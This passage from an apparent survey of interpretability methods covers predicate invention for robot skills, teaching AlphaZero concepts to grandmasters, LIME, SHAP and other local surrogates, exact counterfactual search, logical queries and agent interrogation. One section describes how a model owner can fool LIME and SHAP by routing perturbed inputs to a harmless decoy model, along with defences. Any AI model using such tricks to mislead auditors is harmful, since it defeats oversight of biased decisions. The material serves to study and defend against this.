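$$\Delta(s_i,s_i') = \Delta(s_j,s_j')$$

so that a success and a failure seem to have changed the same things. Yang and colleagues found that most new predicates came from the precondition criterion. Spreading peanut butter needed the other one. No later skill depended on it, so no wrong prediction about a later skill would ever have shown that a predicate for it was missing.

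They prove that once the system has resolved all such pairs, its rules agree with every attempt in the data. They also prove that the average error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but only if GPT-5 always judges correctly whether a predicate holds in an image.

The simulated tests took place in Robotouille, a kitchen with six objects and five skills. The easy problems needed at most 7 steps and the hard ones at most 15. For impossible problems, the right response was to return no plan.

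| Method | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| The simulator's built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| Predicates invented in batches, without contrasting pairs | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| No rules, an AI model chooses each action | 46% | 14% | 20% |

The contrasting pairs account for most of the difference between 23% and 74%, since both methods collected data and learned rules in the same way. The scores in the last column are less impressive. A system that finds hardly any plans won't find one for an impossible task either, so a version that explored at random also scored 100% there, while solving 4% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones.

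On a real robot arm, SkillWrapper learned in three small environments and solved about three quarters of the test problems, while the expert's rules solved two thirds. Yang and colleagues then moved the rules to a larger environment with all five objects, where SkillWrapper tried an average of 4.0 plans per problem, compared with 5.3 for the expert's rules. On a two-armed robot whose mistakes could be irreversible, SkillWrapper overtook every other method they tested within five rounds of learning.

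All these results measure planning. They don't show whether a person would apply a predicate's name to the same images as GPT-5 does, and the proof about agreement with the data would hold even if the name were misleading. Checking this would require giving viewers the same kind of quiz as for "next to". The approach does look promising for the skull, because a model that recognises objects has a good chance of suggesting the skull when given one picture where walking left works and one where it kills the character. Yang and colleagues didn't use SkillWrapper to answer people's questions.

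### Teaching the person a new concept

Sometimes the agent relies on something that people have no word for. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a system more capable than its users might have to teach them new concepts, as tutoring software does. The best evidence that this can work comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) trained probes for a wide range of human chess concepts, such as king safety and whether the player is in check. The probes could read many of these concepts from AlphaZero's network, at least in part, even though it had never seen a human game. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 blocks of layers. The paper also broke the later layers' activations into recurring patterns, most of which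 remained unexplained. These might be concepts without a human name, or intermediate calculations that nobody would want to learn.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people could learn. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, they compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones it had rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ in activation space that separates them:

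$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the rejected continuation. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, keeps most entries at zero. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

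An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), checks this method on concepts with known labels. In one late layer, the inequality held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and only 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. A random direction would score about 50%, so the method is much less reliable for some concepts than for others.

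To find directions useful for teaching, Schut and colleagues kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had not learned but could learn from example positions, which removed 97.6%. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because these fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's own. About 17 of every 1,000 directions would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching study. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first attempted four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

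| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and note that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions could have tested this, but the study had none. The researchers did make that comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, and positions chosen for the concept worked better than random ones.

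The study also tested only one kind of learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* uses the term *ultra-strong machine learning* for a machine that communicates what it has learned in a way that measurably improves a person's performance, and the grandmasters' scores measure this improvement. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different test, in which the person predicts whether a concept is present in new examples. A rule such as "this move requires concept 23" depends on the ability to recognise the concept. A player might find better moves after the lessons and still be unable to say which positions contain concept 23.

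### What an answer is worth without the right word

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that people can understand even unfamiliar machine concepts if given the right explanation. The grandmasters' results mildly support this view, but the grandmasters are among the best players in the world and worked through dozens of difficult puzzles. Few people watching a game would work that hard to learn why a character didn't go left.

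Such a person can still learn from the system that the character dies and at which step. They can then choose between the two plans, but they can't predict what will happen the next time the character goes left. An approximate rule in familiar words can help with prediction if the system also reports what share of the samples are exceptions. For example, the rule "Don't walk left on the lowest level" would exclude some safe moves, but following it would prevent that skull from killing the character.

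Explaining one decision may also take a smaller vocabulary than explaining the concept behind it. In one of the chess puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. Schut and colleagues say they may not have captured the full depth of the concept that links this puzzle to others. But they explain in ordinary chess terms why AlphaZero didn't go straight to e3. White plans to sacrifice the queen later, and the sacrifice works only if the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king.

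## What other small models can be fitted around one decision?

A missing precondition explains why a foil fails. Other small models are better suited to questions about which features of a situation mattered most, what the agent will do next, or what would have to change for it to act differently. Most of these models describe the agent's outputs directly, so they don't need access to its model of the world.

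### A weight for each feature

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, usually fits a weighted sum. It makes many altered copies of one input, records the network's output for each copy, and looks for a sum that matches these outputs, with most emphasis on the copies closest to the original. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the objective as

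$$\arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{x' \in X'} \pi_x(x')\,[f(x') - g(x')]^2 \;+\; \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is the original input and $X'$ is the set of altered copies. The proximity $\pi_x(x')$ is larger for copies closer to $x$. The first term is therefore the local error of a candidate sum $g$. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity and grows with the number of non-zero weights.

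Suppose the robot at the locked door has a network that outputs 1 if it predicts that the door will open and 0 if not, and that it outputs 1 only when the robot is at the door with the key. Each change to the original situation halves the proximity.

| Situation | Network's output | Proximity | Output of the fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the door with the key (the original) | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
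| At the door without the key | 0 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Elsewhere with the key | 0 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Elsewhere without the key | 0 | 0.25 | −0.44 |

The best sum is −0.44 + 0.67 × at-door + 0.67 × has-key, with a local error of 0.11. Leaving out one concept raises the error to 0.33, and leaving out both raises it to 0.56. If each non-zero weight adds a penalty of 0.1, the totals are 0.31 with both concepts, 0.43 with one and 0.56 with neither, so LIME keeps both.

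The person learns that both concepts pushed the network equally towards "open". The weights don't show that the door needs both, because a network that added 0.67 for each concept would get the same explanation. The weights also depend on how quickly proximity falls with each change. If each change divided it by ten, both weights would be 0.91.

In return, LIME works on any classifier that accepts altered inputs, whatever happens inside it. SHAP, a closely related method, takes its proximity weights from game theory, so that the contributions add up to the difference between this output and the average one. Other versions replace the sum with a decision tree, which can represent "both are needed" as two questions in a row. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes the trade-off between making the surrogate simple enough to read and making it flexible enough to follow the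 network's boundary between one answer and another.

### A logical rule about an image

For a picture, LIME switches patches of pixels off and gives each patch a weight. If a green block and a blue block both get high weights, the viewer still can't tell whether the network needed both blocks to be present or needed one to be on top of the other. LIME-Aleph, which Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019) present in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, looks for the relation. It combines LIME with Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples:

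1. LIME selects the patches that count most in favour of the network's answer.
2. The system names each patch's colour and lists the spatial relations between patches, such as "left of" or "on".
3. For each relation, it swaps the two patches in the image and works out which relations hold afterwards.
4. It runs the network on the altered image. If the score for the answer is still at least 0.8, the image becomes a positive example. Otherwise it becomes a negative one.
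5. Aleph searches for a rule that covers as many positive examples as possible and avoids the negative ones.

Aleph writes its rules in the programming language Prolog. Rabold and colleagues give this example:

```
stack(Stack) :- contains(Block1, Stack),
                contains(Block2, Stack),
                on(Block2, Block1).
```

It means that something is a stack if it contains two blocks and one is on the other.

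LIME-Aleph was tested on small artificial images of coloured squares. One network had learned to recognise images with a green square to the left of a blue one. LIME-Aleph produced three positive and four negative examples from a single image, and from these Aleph found exactly the right rule.

A second network had learned to recognise towers, which have a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square stacked on it in either order. With three patches, the learned rule required only that the cyan square be on another square. It fitted 9 of the 11 examples, but it would accept a stack with green at the bottom and blue at the top, which isn't a tower. With four patches, the rule required cyan to be above blue and left out the green square. Every tower satisfies both rules, but neither is enough to recognise one.

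The method also needs patches that it can swap cleanly. This is easy on a grid of equal squares but hard in a photograph, where parts such as windows and doors have different shapes. Rabold and colleagues left photographs and tests with people for later work.

### An equation

Some questions are about quantities, such as how a predicted house price depends on local incomes. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, fits an equation that can multiply and divide features as well as add them. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, built it into a software package that turns parts of neural networks into equations. Their version looks for the equation $s$ that minimises

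$$E(s) + M\sum_{n \in N} \bigl(f(n) - s(n)\bigr)^2$$

Here $E(s)$ is LIME's local error, computed over randomly generated points. The sum adds the errors on $N$, the nearest cases from the real data, and $M$ sets the weight of those errors.

An evolutionary search generates the candidates by repeatedly altering and recombining the better equations. It keeps the most accurate equation of each length, then chooses the one that gains the most accuracy per added symbol:

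$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

Suppose three more symbols halve the error, for a score of 0.23, and another five cut the remaining error by a tenth, for a score of 0.02. The search then stops at the shorter equation.

Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME at five points in each of eight datasets. For the two datasets that involved predicting a number, Californian house prices and concrete strength, they report $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match with the network, 0 for a surrogate no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. SLIME beat LIME at all ten points, but its $R^2$ was still negative at four of them, and LIME's was negative at nine. The set-up may explain part of the gap, because the test points came from the same kind of neighbourhood as SLIME's training points,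 while LIME ran with its default settings.

One of the four failures is a very readable equation for a district's house prices:

$$\text{price} = 1.43 \times \frac{\text{income}}{\text{people per household}} - 0.36 \times \text{rooms}$$

It looks like a sensible economic rule, but its $R^2$ was −0.17. The best equation for the same dataset reached 0.81 but had five variables and three fractions. Equations become even harder to read when there are many features. In census data with 108 features, one equation combined nine of them in nested brackets.

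### A program

An equation describes one output. To describe a whole sequence of actions, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use short Python programs. Their method, ROTE, gives a language model a record of what an agent saw and did, and asks it for many programs that could have produced this behaviour. It then weights each program $\lambda$ by how well it fits the record $h$:

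$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p(\lambda)\prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

Here $o_i$ is what the agent observed at step $i$ and $a_i$ is what it did. Each program predicts one action per step. ROTE gives that action a probability of $1-\epsilon$ and splits $\epsilon$ evenly among the others, so one surprising action doesn't eliminate a program. With six actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent's actual action has probability 0.9 under a program that predicted it and 0.02 under one that didn't. If two programs start out equally likely, one that gets one more step right ends up 45 times as likely as the other.

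In one ROTE example, a household robot picks up a toy. It might be tidying the bedroom or taking toys to the chairs in the living room, and programs for both remain plausible. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, the programs for taking toys to the chairs become more plausible, and ROTE runs them to predict the next action.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with ten scripted behaviours, such as patrolling or collecting blocks. It predicted the scripted agents' actions more accurately than three rival methods, by up to 50% in some comparisons. The researchers also asked ten people to act out the scripts and 25 others to watch 20 steps and predict the next five. ROTE predicted people's next action about as accurately as the human observers did. It was more accurate than the observers on repetitive behaviour, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, and less accurate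 on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

The programs also worked on a new grid, although less accurately, and in a household simulator whose agents were language models. But ROTE represents the agent as a fixed script even when the agent is planning towards a goal, so a program can predict an agent well and still give the wrong reason for what it does. Jha and colleagues do not claim to infer beliefs or goals.

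*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to explain single mistakes on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model receives a correct program for the puzzle and suggests edits to a few of its lines. The system runs each edited program and keeps it only if its output matches the wrong answer, though up to two cells may differ in grids of ten or more cells.

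In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third, which suggests that people who gave this answer overlooked the third example.

With 15 attempts per wrong answer, the method reproduced 49% of 7,402 human errors. It reproduced between 51% and 63% of the errors made by two AI models, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. On the puzzles where LeGris and colleagues ran the comparison, trying every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million in all, reproduced only about a quarter of the human errors.

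These shares measure fit rather than prediction, because the language model saw each wrong answer before it suggested any edits. Several programs can also fit the same mistake, and the median for human errors was two programs. To check how much this matters, LeGris and colleagues created 148 errors with known causes. With up to three edits, the method found a matching program for all but one, but it identified the right type of mistake only 76% of the time. Some of the misidentifications came from mislabelling, and most of the rest came from different programs that gave the same answer.

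### An exact search around one action

Every surrogate described so far can disagree with the system it describes. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids this by not fitting a surrogate. It applies to agents that always choose the same action in the same state, where a state consists of separate factors such as position and destination. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, plus 1 for each other factor that differs.

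The search starts at the state in question, moves outward one unit of distance at a time, and queries the policy for its action in each new state. If the action is unchanged, the state joins the *robustness region* and the search continues from there. The search stops at any state where the action differs. The closest of these states are the *minimal counterfactuals*, which show the smallest changes that would alter the decision.

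One test used a game in which a taxi collects a passenger and takes them to a destination. When the taxi was on the passenger's square, a trained agent chose "pick up". The robustness region for that decision contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi one square or putting the passenger elsewhere changed the action. In another state, where the agent was driving south to reach the passenger, the region contained 125 states.

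Unlike a precondition search, STACHE could expose the agent that jumps at a certain spot whether or not the skull is there. If the skull's presence is one of the factors, STACHE would find that the agent still jumps without the skull, and that moving the character one step away changes the action. But STACHE can't show the viewer what would happen if the character walked left, because it never runs that alternative.

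Elashkin and Grumberg treat the small region for "pick up" as a sign of precision, but a region of two states in a navigation task as a sign of fragile behaviour, so size alone isn't enough to interpret a region. Large regions take a long time to search, so Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops once it has found all the nearest changes. The factors also have to mean something to people.

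### Questions written in logic

STACHE answers two fixed questions. With FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic, people can write their own. Arenas, Baez and colleagues, in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, designed it for classifiers whose features and answers are all yes or no. Their example is a bank whose model uses seven features to accept or reject loan applications. Someone asks whether it would ever accept a married person without children:

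$$\exists x\,\bigl(\mathrm{POS}(x) \wedge (\bot,\bot,\bot,\bot,0,1,\bot) \subseteq x\bigr)$$

$\mathrm{POS}(x)$ means the model accepts applicant $x$. The symbol $\bot$ leaves a feature open, and $\subseteq$ means that $x$ matches every feature that isn't open. The fifth and sixth features are having children and being married.

FOIL queries can also find a *sufficient reason*, a partial description that guarantees the answer whatever the values of the other concepts. When the robot is at the door with the key, the smallest sufficient reason for "open" is both concepts together, because the door stays shut if either is missing. When the robot is elsewhere without the key, either "not at the door" or "no key" is sufficient for "shut". LIME's two equal weights can't express this difference between needing both concepts and needing only one.

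The answers are hard to compute. Seven features allow 128 possible applicants, but 300 features allow more than $10^{90}$, so a program has to exploit the model's structure instead of checking every case. This works well for simple queries on decision trees. A prototype ran 60 queries on trees with up to 350 features, averaging 0.2 seconds per query and never taking more than 2.5 seconds.

Other queries are hard even for decision trees, which people often regard as easy to interpret. One is whether a partial description fits any accepted case that would stay accepted no matter which single feature changed. Arenas and colleagues proved that this query is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can answer it unless P equals NP. FOIL also can't express some useful queries, and *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) shows that finding the sufficient reason with the fewest features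 is one of them.

*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to compare the number of features in two descriptions, which makes that question possible. It also restricts how the parts of a query can combine, so any given query needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a standard program for logic problems. This guarantee requires a quick way to check whether every completion of a partial description gets the same answer. Decision trees and certain logic circuits allow such a check, but neural networks in general do not. Someone could fit a tree to the network and query that, but the answers would be exact only for the tree.

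### Different explanations for the same decision

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. *ITL-LIME* (2025) measures how closely the selected features agree across runs, where 1 means they are always the same. In one test on a neural network, LIME scored 0.79, an improved version called S-LIME scored 0.97, and ITL-LIME, which replaces the random copies with real cases, scored 1.

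How serious this is depends on the task. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports very consistent LIME explanations for detecting faults in energy systems. For predictions of energy use, the explanations of a neural network varied more near the boundaries between building types. A weighted sum is least stable where the network's behaviour changes abruptly, because a few extra samples on one side of the boundary can change the fitted weights.

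*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) presents an algorithm that exploits the instability by searching for changes to a text that alter LIME's explanation of how a classifier labelled it.

Repeating the run and checking that the explanations agree is sensible, but explanations that agree can still be wrong. The door example used all four possible situations, so every run would give the same weights, and those weights would not show that the door needs both concepts. Even a stable explanation therefore needs a separate check of how well the surrogate fits. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that a more flexible surrogate, HF-LIME, had lower error and less variation than LIME on all the datasets tested.

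### Deceiving a surrogate on purpose

Slack and colleagues showed that the owner of a classifier can control what LIME and SHAP report. Many of the altered copies don't look like real data, and a second classifier can learn to recognise them. The owner then deploys a combination of two models:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

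A biased model $f$ makes the decisions about real people, but a harmless model $\psi$ handles the altered copies, so the explanation describes $\psi$.

In one test, $f$ used only race to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and $\psi$ used a meaningless feature that the researchers had added. LIME ranked the meaningless feature first for every defendant in the test set. For one defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its weight for the meaningless feature went from 0 to 0.42. The combined model still agreed with $f$ on every real case. The same attack worked less well on SHAP, where it removed race from first place for 84% of defendants and the combined model agreed with $f$ on 91% of real cases.

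In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) developed a defence that compares the model's answer for each altered copy with its answers for the most similar real cases. If the answers are inconsistent, the defence discards the copy and generates another. Carmichael and Scheirer scored each explanation by how highly it ranked the features the model used. In the reoffending test, the attack lowered LIME's score from 0.31 to 0.23 with one meaningless feature and to 0.10 with two. The defence restored the score to 0.30 and 0.31 respectively.

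They can also test whether a model is using this trick. For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 detected every attack without a false alarm, but for LIME only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did. Someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know this narrow range in advance, so repairing LIME's explanations looks more dependable than detecting the attack.

Other defences generate more realistic copies in the first place. This addresses the cause, since Slack and colleagues found that their attack failed when the second classifier couldn't distinguish the copies from real data. One such method, CLIME, needs an expert to write down which combinations of features are possible.

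STACHE has a similar weakness even though its search is exact. It queries the policy on states that may never occur in play, and an owner could program the policy to behave differently in those states. A FOIL query covers every possible input, including the real ones, so it could expose the bias, but only if the whole combination were available in a form FOIL can handle.

| Method | Question it suits | What it needs | Main weakness |
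|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weighted sum) | Which features pushed towards this output? | Outputs for altered inputs | Hides combinations, can vary between runs, easy to deceive |
| LIME-Aleph (logical rule) | Which relation between parts mattered? | Nameable parts that can trade places | Rules can be too general; tested only on artificial images |
| SLIME (equation) | How does the output vary with these quantities? | A few numerical features | Readable equations may fit badly |
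| ROTE (program) | What will the agent do next? | A record of behaviour and a language model | May predict well for the wrong reason |
| Edited programs | What rule would produce this mistake? | A correct program to edit | Reproduces about half of human errors, often in several ways |
| STACHE (exact search) | What is the smallest change that alters the action? | Meaningful factors and access to the policy | Slow for large regions; doesn't show what the foil leads to |
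| FOIL (logical query) | Does any case, or every case, have this property? | A model with a suitable structure, such as a decision tree | Some queries are intractable; no general guarantee for neural networks |

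## Can an outside examiner build the model by questioning the system?

Most of the methods so far explain a particular decision. A shop about to buy a delivery robot has no decision to explain yet, but it wants to know what the robot can do and under what conditions. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019; published at AAAI 2021) uses an examiner, a separate program that questions the robot and records the preconditions and effects of all its actions.

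### The agent interrogation algorithm

The examiner gets the vocabulary from the user, with a definition of each concept that a program can check in a simulator. It gets a list of instructions from the agent, such as "load this package into this truck at this place", and needs a simulator in which the agent can carry them out. The agent doesn't have to know the user's vocabulary or contain any explicit rules.

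In every question, the examiner asks the agent what happens if it carries out a given plan from a given state. The agent answers with the number of steps that worked and the final state. For example, if the plan is to load the same package twice, only the first step works, and the package ends up in the truck. The examiner translates the final state into the user's concepts, so the agent can return it as raw simulator data or even as a picture.

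The examiner can't test every possible model separately, because there are far too many. An action can require a concept to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, and it can make the concept true, make it false or leave it alone. That gives nine combinations. Verma and colleagues exclude the two in which an action sets a concept to the value it already requires. This leaves seven options for each pair of action and concept, so two actions and five concepts give $7^{2 \times 5} = 282{,}475{,}249$ possible models.

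The algorithm therefore fills in the model one entry at a time. An entry is the role of one concept in the preconditions or effects of one action, and it has three candidates: true, false and absent. For each pair of candidates, a planning program looks for a starting state and a plan that would turn out differently under the two. The agent carries out the plan, and the examiner drops a candidate that predicted the wrong result. Each candidate leaves all later entries open, so dropping one rules out every complete model that contains it, which is 3ⁿ models when n entries are still open.

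For example, the examiner might know that loading a truck puts the package in the truck, but not whether the package still counts as being at the depot. Under candidate A it doesn't, and under candidate B it does. The examiner places the truck and the package at the depot and has the agent load the package once. In the final state, the package is in the truck and not at the depot, which eliminates B.

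Preconditions are harder, because a failure can have several causes. Suppose candidate C requires both the truck and the package to be at the depot, while D requires only the truck. The examiner puts the package somewhere else, and loading fails. This fits C but doesn't yet rule out D, because loading may have failed due to a precondition that neither candidate includes, such as an open tailgate. The examiner therefore looks for a state in which loading works and tests each concept separately from there. If moving only the package away makes loading fail, D is wrong.

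Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and that every model it returns behaves exactly like the agent's own. The proof assumes that actions have fixed results, that the relevant facts are visible and that the agent doesn't change during the questioning. It also assumes that STRIPS rules in the user's vocabulary can describe the agent fully, with preconditions joined only by "and". The door that opens with either a key or a crowbar violates the last assumption, unless the vocabulary combines the two into one concept.

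The tests used ten tasks from planning competitions, including these five:

| Task | Concepts | Actions | Entries to fill | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |

The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of entries. Freecell, a card game, took about 2.2 seconds per question, or 20 minutes in total, while the other tasks took a few hundredths of a second per question or less.

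However, the agents in these tests were sets of planning rules hidden from the examiner, so a correct model in the right form had to exist. Two other agents, for Sokoban and a game with locked doors, returned pictures, which the researchers translated using classifiers they had written. The examiner found the correct models after averages of 201 and 252 questions. These games also ran on written planning rules, so none of the twelve agents was a trained network.

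### Why asking works better than watching

Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, give the example of a robot that has only delivered blue crates. A program that learns by watching might conclude that crates have to be blue. It could also miss a real precondition. If every trip it saw stayed within one city, it couldn't tell whether the truck can drive to another. An examiner can settle both points by trying a red crate and a trip to another city.

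In the tests, FAMA, a program that learns from recorded behaviour, sometimes got close to the correct model sooner than the examiner did. But its accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more recordings, so a user wouldn't have known when to stop adding more.

Asking has limits too. Verma and Srivastava acknowledge that changing one concept sometimes changes others, as with the key that turns on the light.

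They also consider a more informative answer, in which the agent names the precondition that wasn't met. Two questions per action would then be enough, so Freecell would need 20 questions instead of 535. But an agent that doesn't store its own rules might have to try the action in every possible state to find the answer. It would also have to answer in the user's words, which is the problem the examiner was supposed to solve.

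In both versions, the examiner chooses the plan and the agent only carries it out. The rules therefore describe what the agent's instructions do, but not why its policy prefers one over another. If the answers come from an external simulator, the rules describe that simulator. Verma and colleagues suggest that an agent with a reliable model of its own could answer from that model instead, and the rules would then describe what the agent expects to happen.

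### Describing what an agent can achieve

Keystrokes have the same effects for every player of a game, so rules about them are of little use in describing a particular agent. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021; conference publication 2022), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, describe what the agent can achieve with those keystrokes. Their example is a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero, Link, has to defeat the monster Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. One capability their program discovers is that a player next to a living monster can reach a state where the monster is dead and its cell is empty.

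Nobody gives the program a list of capabilities. It finds them as follows:

1. It gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a target state, and records the states the agent passes through.
2. It translates these states into the user's vocabulary and removes consecutive repeats. The vocabulary for the Zelda game has no word for the direction Link is facing, for example, so turning around leaves the description unchanged.
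3. It treats each remaining change as a candidate capability, with the concepts that changed as its effects.
4. It replaces specific objects with slots, so that "Ganon" becomes "a monster", and merges candidates that then have the same form.
5. It questions the agent to complete the preconditions and effects.

The program sends the agent a series of states, called waypoints, because the agent has no command for "defeat the monster" and so can't be given a plan made up of capabilities. The agent tries to get from each waypoint to the next by its own methods. Suppose one candidate rule requires the monster, Ganon, to be alive and another requires it to be dead. The program starts the agent next to a living Ganon and sets a target state without Ganon. If the agent reaches that state, the rule requiring a dead monster is wrong.

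These answers depend on the agent's decisions as well as on the game. Verma and colleagues tested the method in four grid games, with agents that either followed hand-coded policies or searched for a route with A*, a standard search algorithm. Modelling the policy agents took more questions in almost all cases, because many waypoints weren't on the routes their policies would take. When such an agent fails to reach a waypoint, another player might still reach it. An examiner could also use the method on a trained policy, but these tests didn't include one.

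The guarantee for this method assumes that the agent can move, in either direction, between any two states that look the same in the user's vocabulary. States that differ only in the direction Link is facing meet this condition, since he can turn around. But suppose he needed arrows to defeat Ganon, couldn't replace them, and the user had no word for arrows. States with and without arrows would then have the same description, but Link couldn't get back to a state with arrows once he ran out. The learned rule might predict a victory even when he had no arrows and couldn't win.

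### Commands with uncertain results

A fixed plan works poorly as a question when the next step depends on the result of the last one. In their 2023 work on the café robot, Verma and colleagues therefore have the examiner send a short policy. For example, if there is an item on the table and the arm is empty, the robot should pick up the item, and if it is holding an item away from the dishwasher, it should go to the dishwasher. The robot runs the policy several times (five in their tests), and the examiner counts how often each outcome occurs.

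Questions about all the concepts add to these counts. With five concepts, questions about both preconditions and effects for each, and five runs per question, every command gets at least 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 trials. If picking up an item works 70% of the time, an estimate from 50 trials will typically be off by about six percentage points, which is accurate enough to plan a café shift. But a rare accident that happens once in 200 attempts has a 78% chance of never appearing in 50 trials. The probabilities are proven correct only as the number of runs grows without limit.

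The tests covered five simulated systems, including the café robot, a first-responder robot and a lift controller, all of which used planning software rather than trained policies. On four of the systems, Verma and colleagues compared their examiner with GLIB, a program that explores by setting goals for the agent. The examiner needed at most 4% of the samples that one version of GLIB took to reach its best accuracy. GLIB did slightly better only on the warehouse robot, which had few commands with uncertain results. The examiner learned from a single small problem with at most seven objects, and its rules remained accurate on problems with twice as many. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of concepts and to the number of commands.

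### Questioning trained networks

*Learning Horn envelopes via queries from language models* (2024) applies a similar idea to neural networks built on BERT, an early language model. It extracts Horn rules, which state that if certain things are all true, then something else is too. The underlying theory uses two kinds of question. The first is how the network classifies a particular example. The second is whether a whole list of rules is correct and, if not, what a counterexample would be.

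A network that only classifies examples can't be used to check a list of rules directly, so the preprint *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023) compares the list with the network's answers on a random batch of examples. If the list is wrong for 1% of such examples, a batch of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The extracted rules revealed gender biases about occupations. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if Horn rules describe the network closely, but takes exponential time in the worst case.

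These examiners all follow a fixed procedure for choosing questions, but a language model can choose its own. Geng (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, found that language models were better at working out hidden programs, formal languages and equations when they could choose inputs to test than when they only saw examples. Geng also gave one model's chosen inputs to another model, and found that part of the benefit came from doing the choosing.

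The questions can also be whole tasks. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses one model to generate tasks that test what another can do. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new kinds of task in 25 groups, including basic multi-step instructions that the model unexpectedly failed to follow. A user could consult the resulting catalogue of strengths and weaknesses before relying on the model, but it contains no preconditions that would explain a particular failure.

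### An audit with planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested a language model as an examiner in a setting where they knew the right answers. They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train four kinds of model: a logistic regression, two kinds based on decision trees, and a neural network. Each kind had two versions that used 25 facts about a patient, one to predict death within six months and the other to predict death or dependency. They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in each copy, giving 32 models in all.

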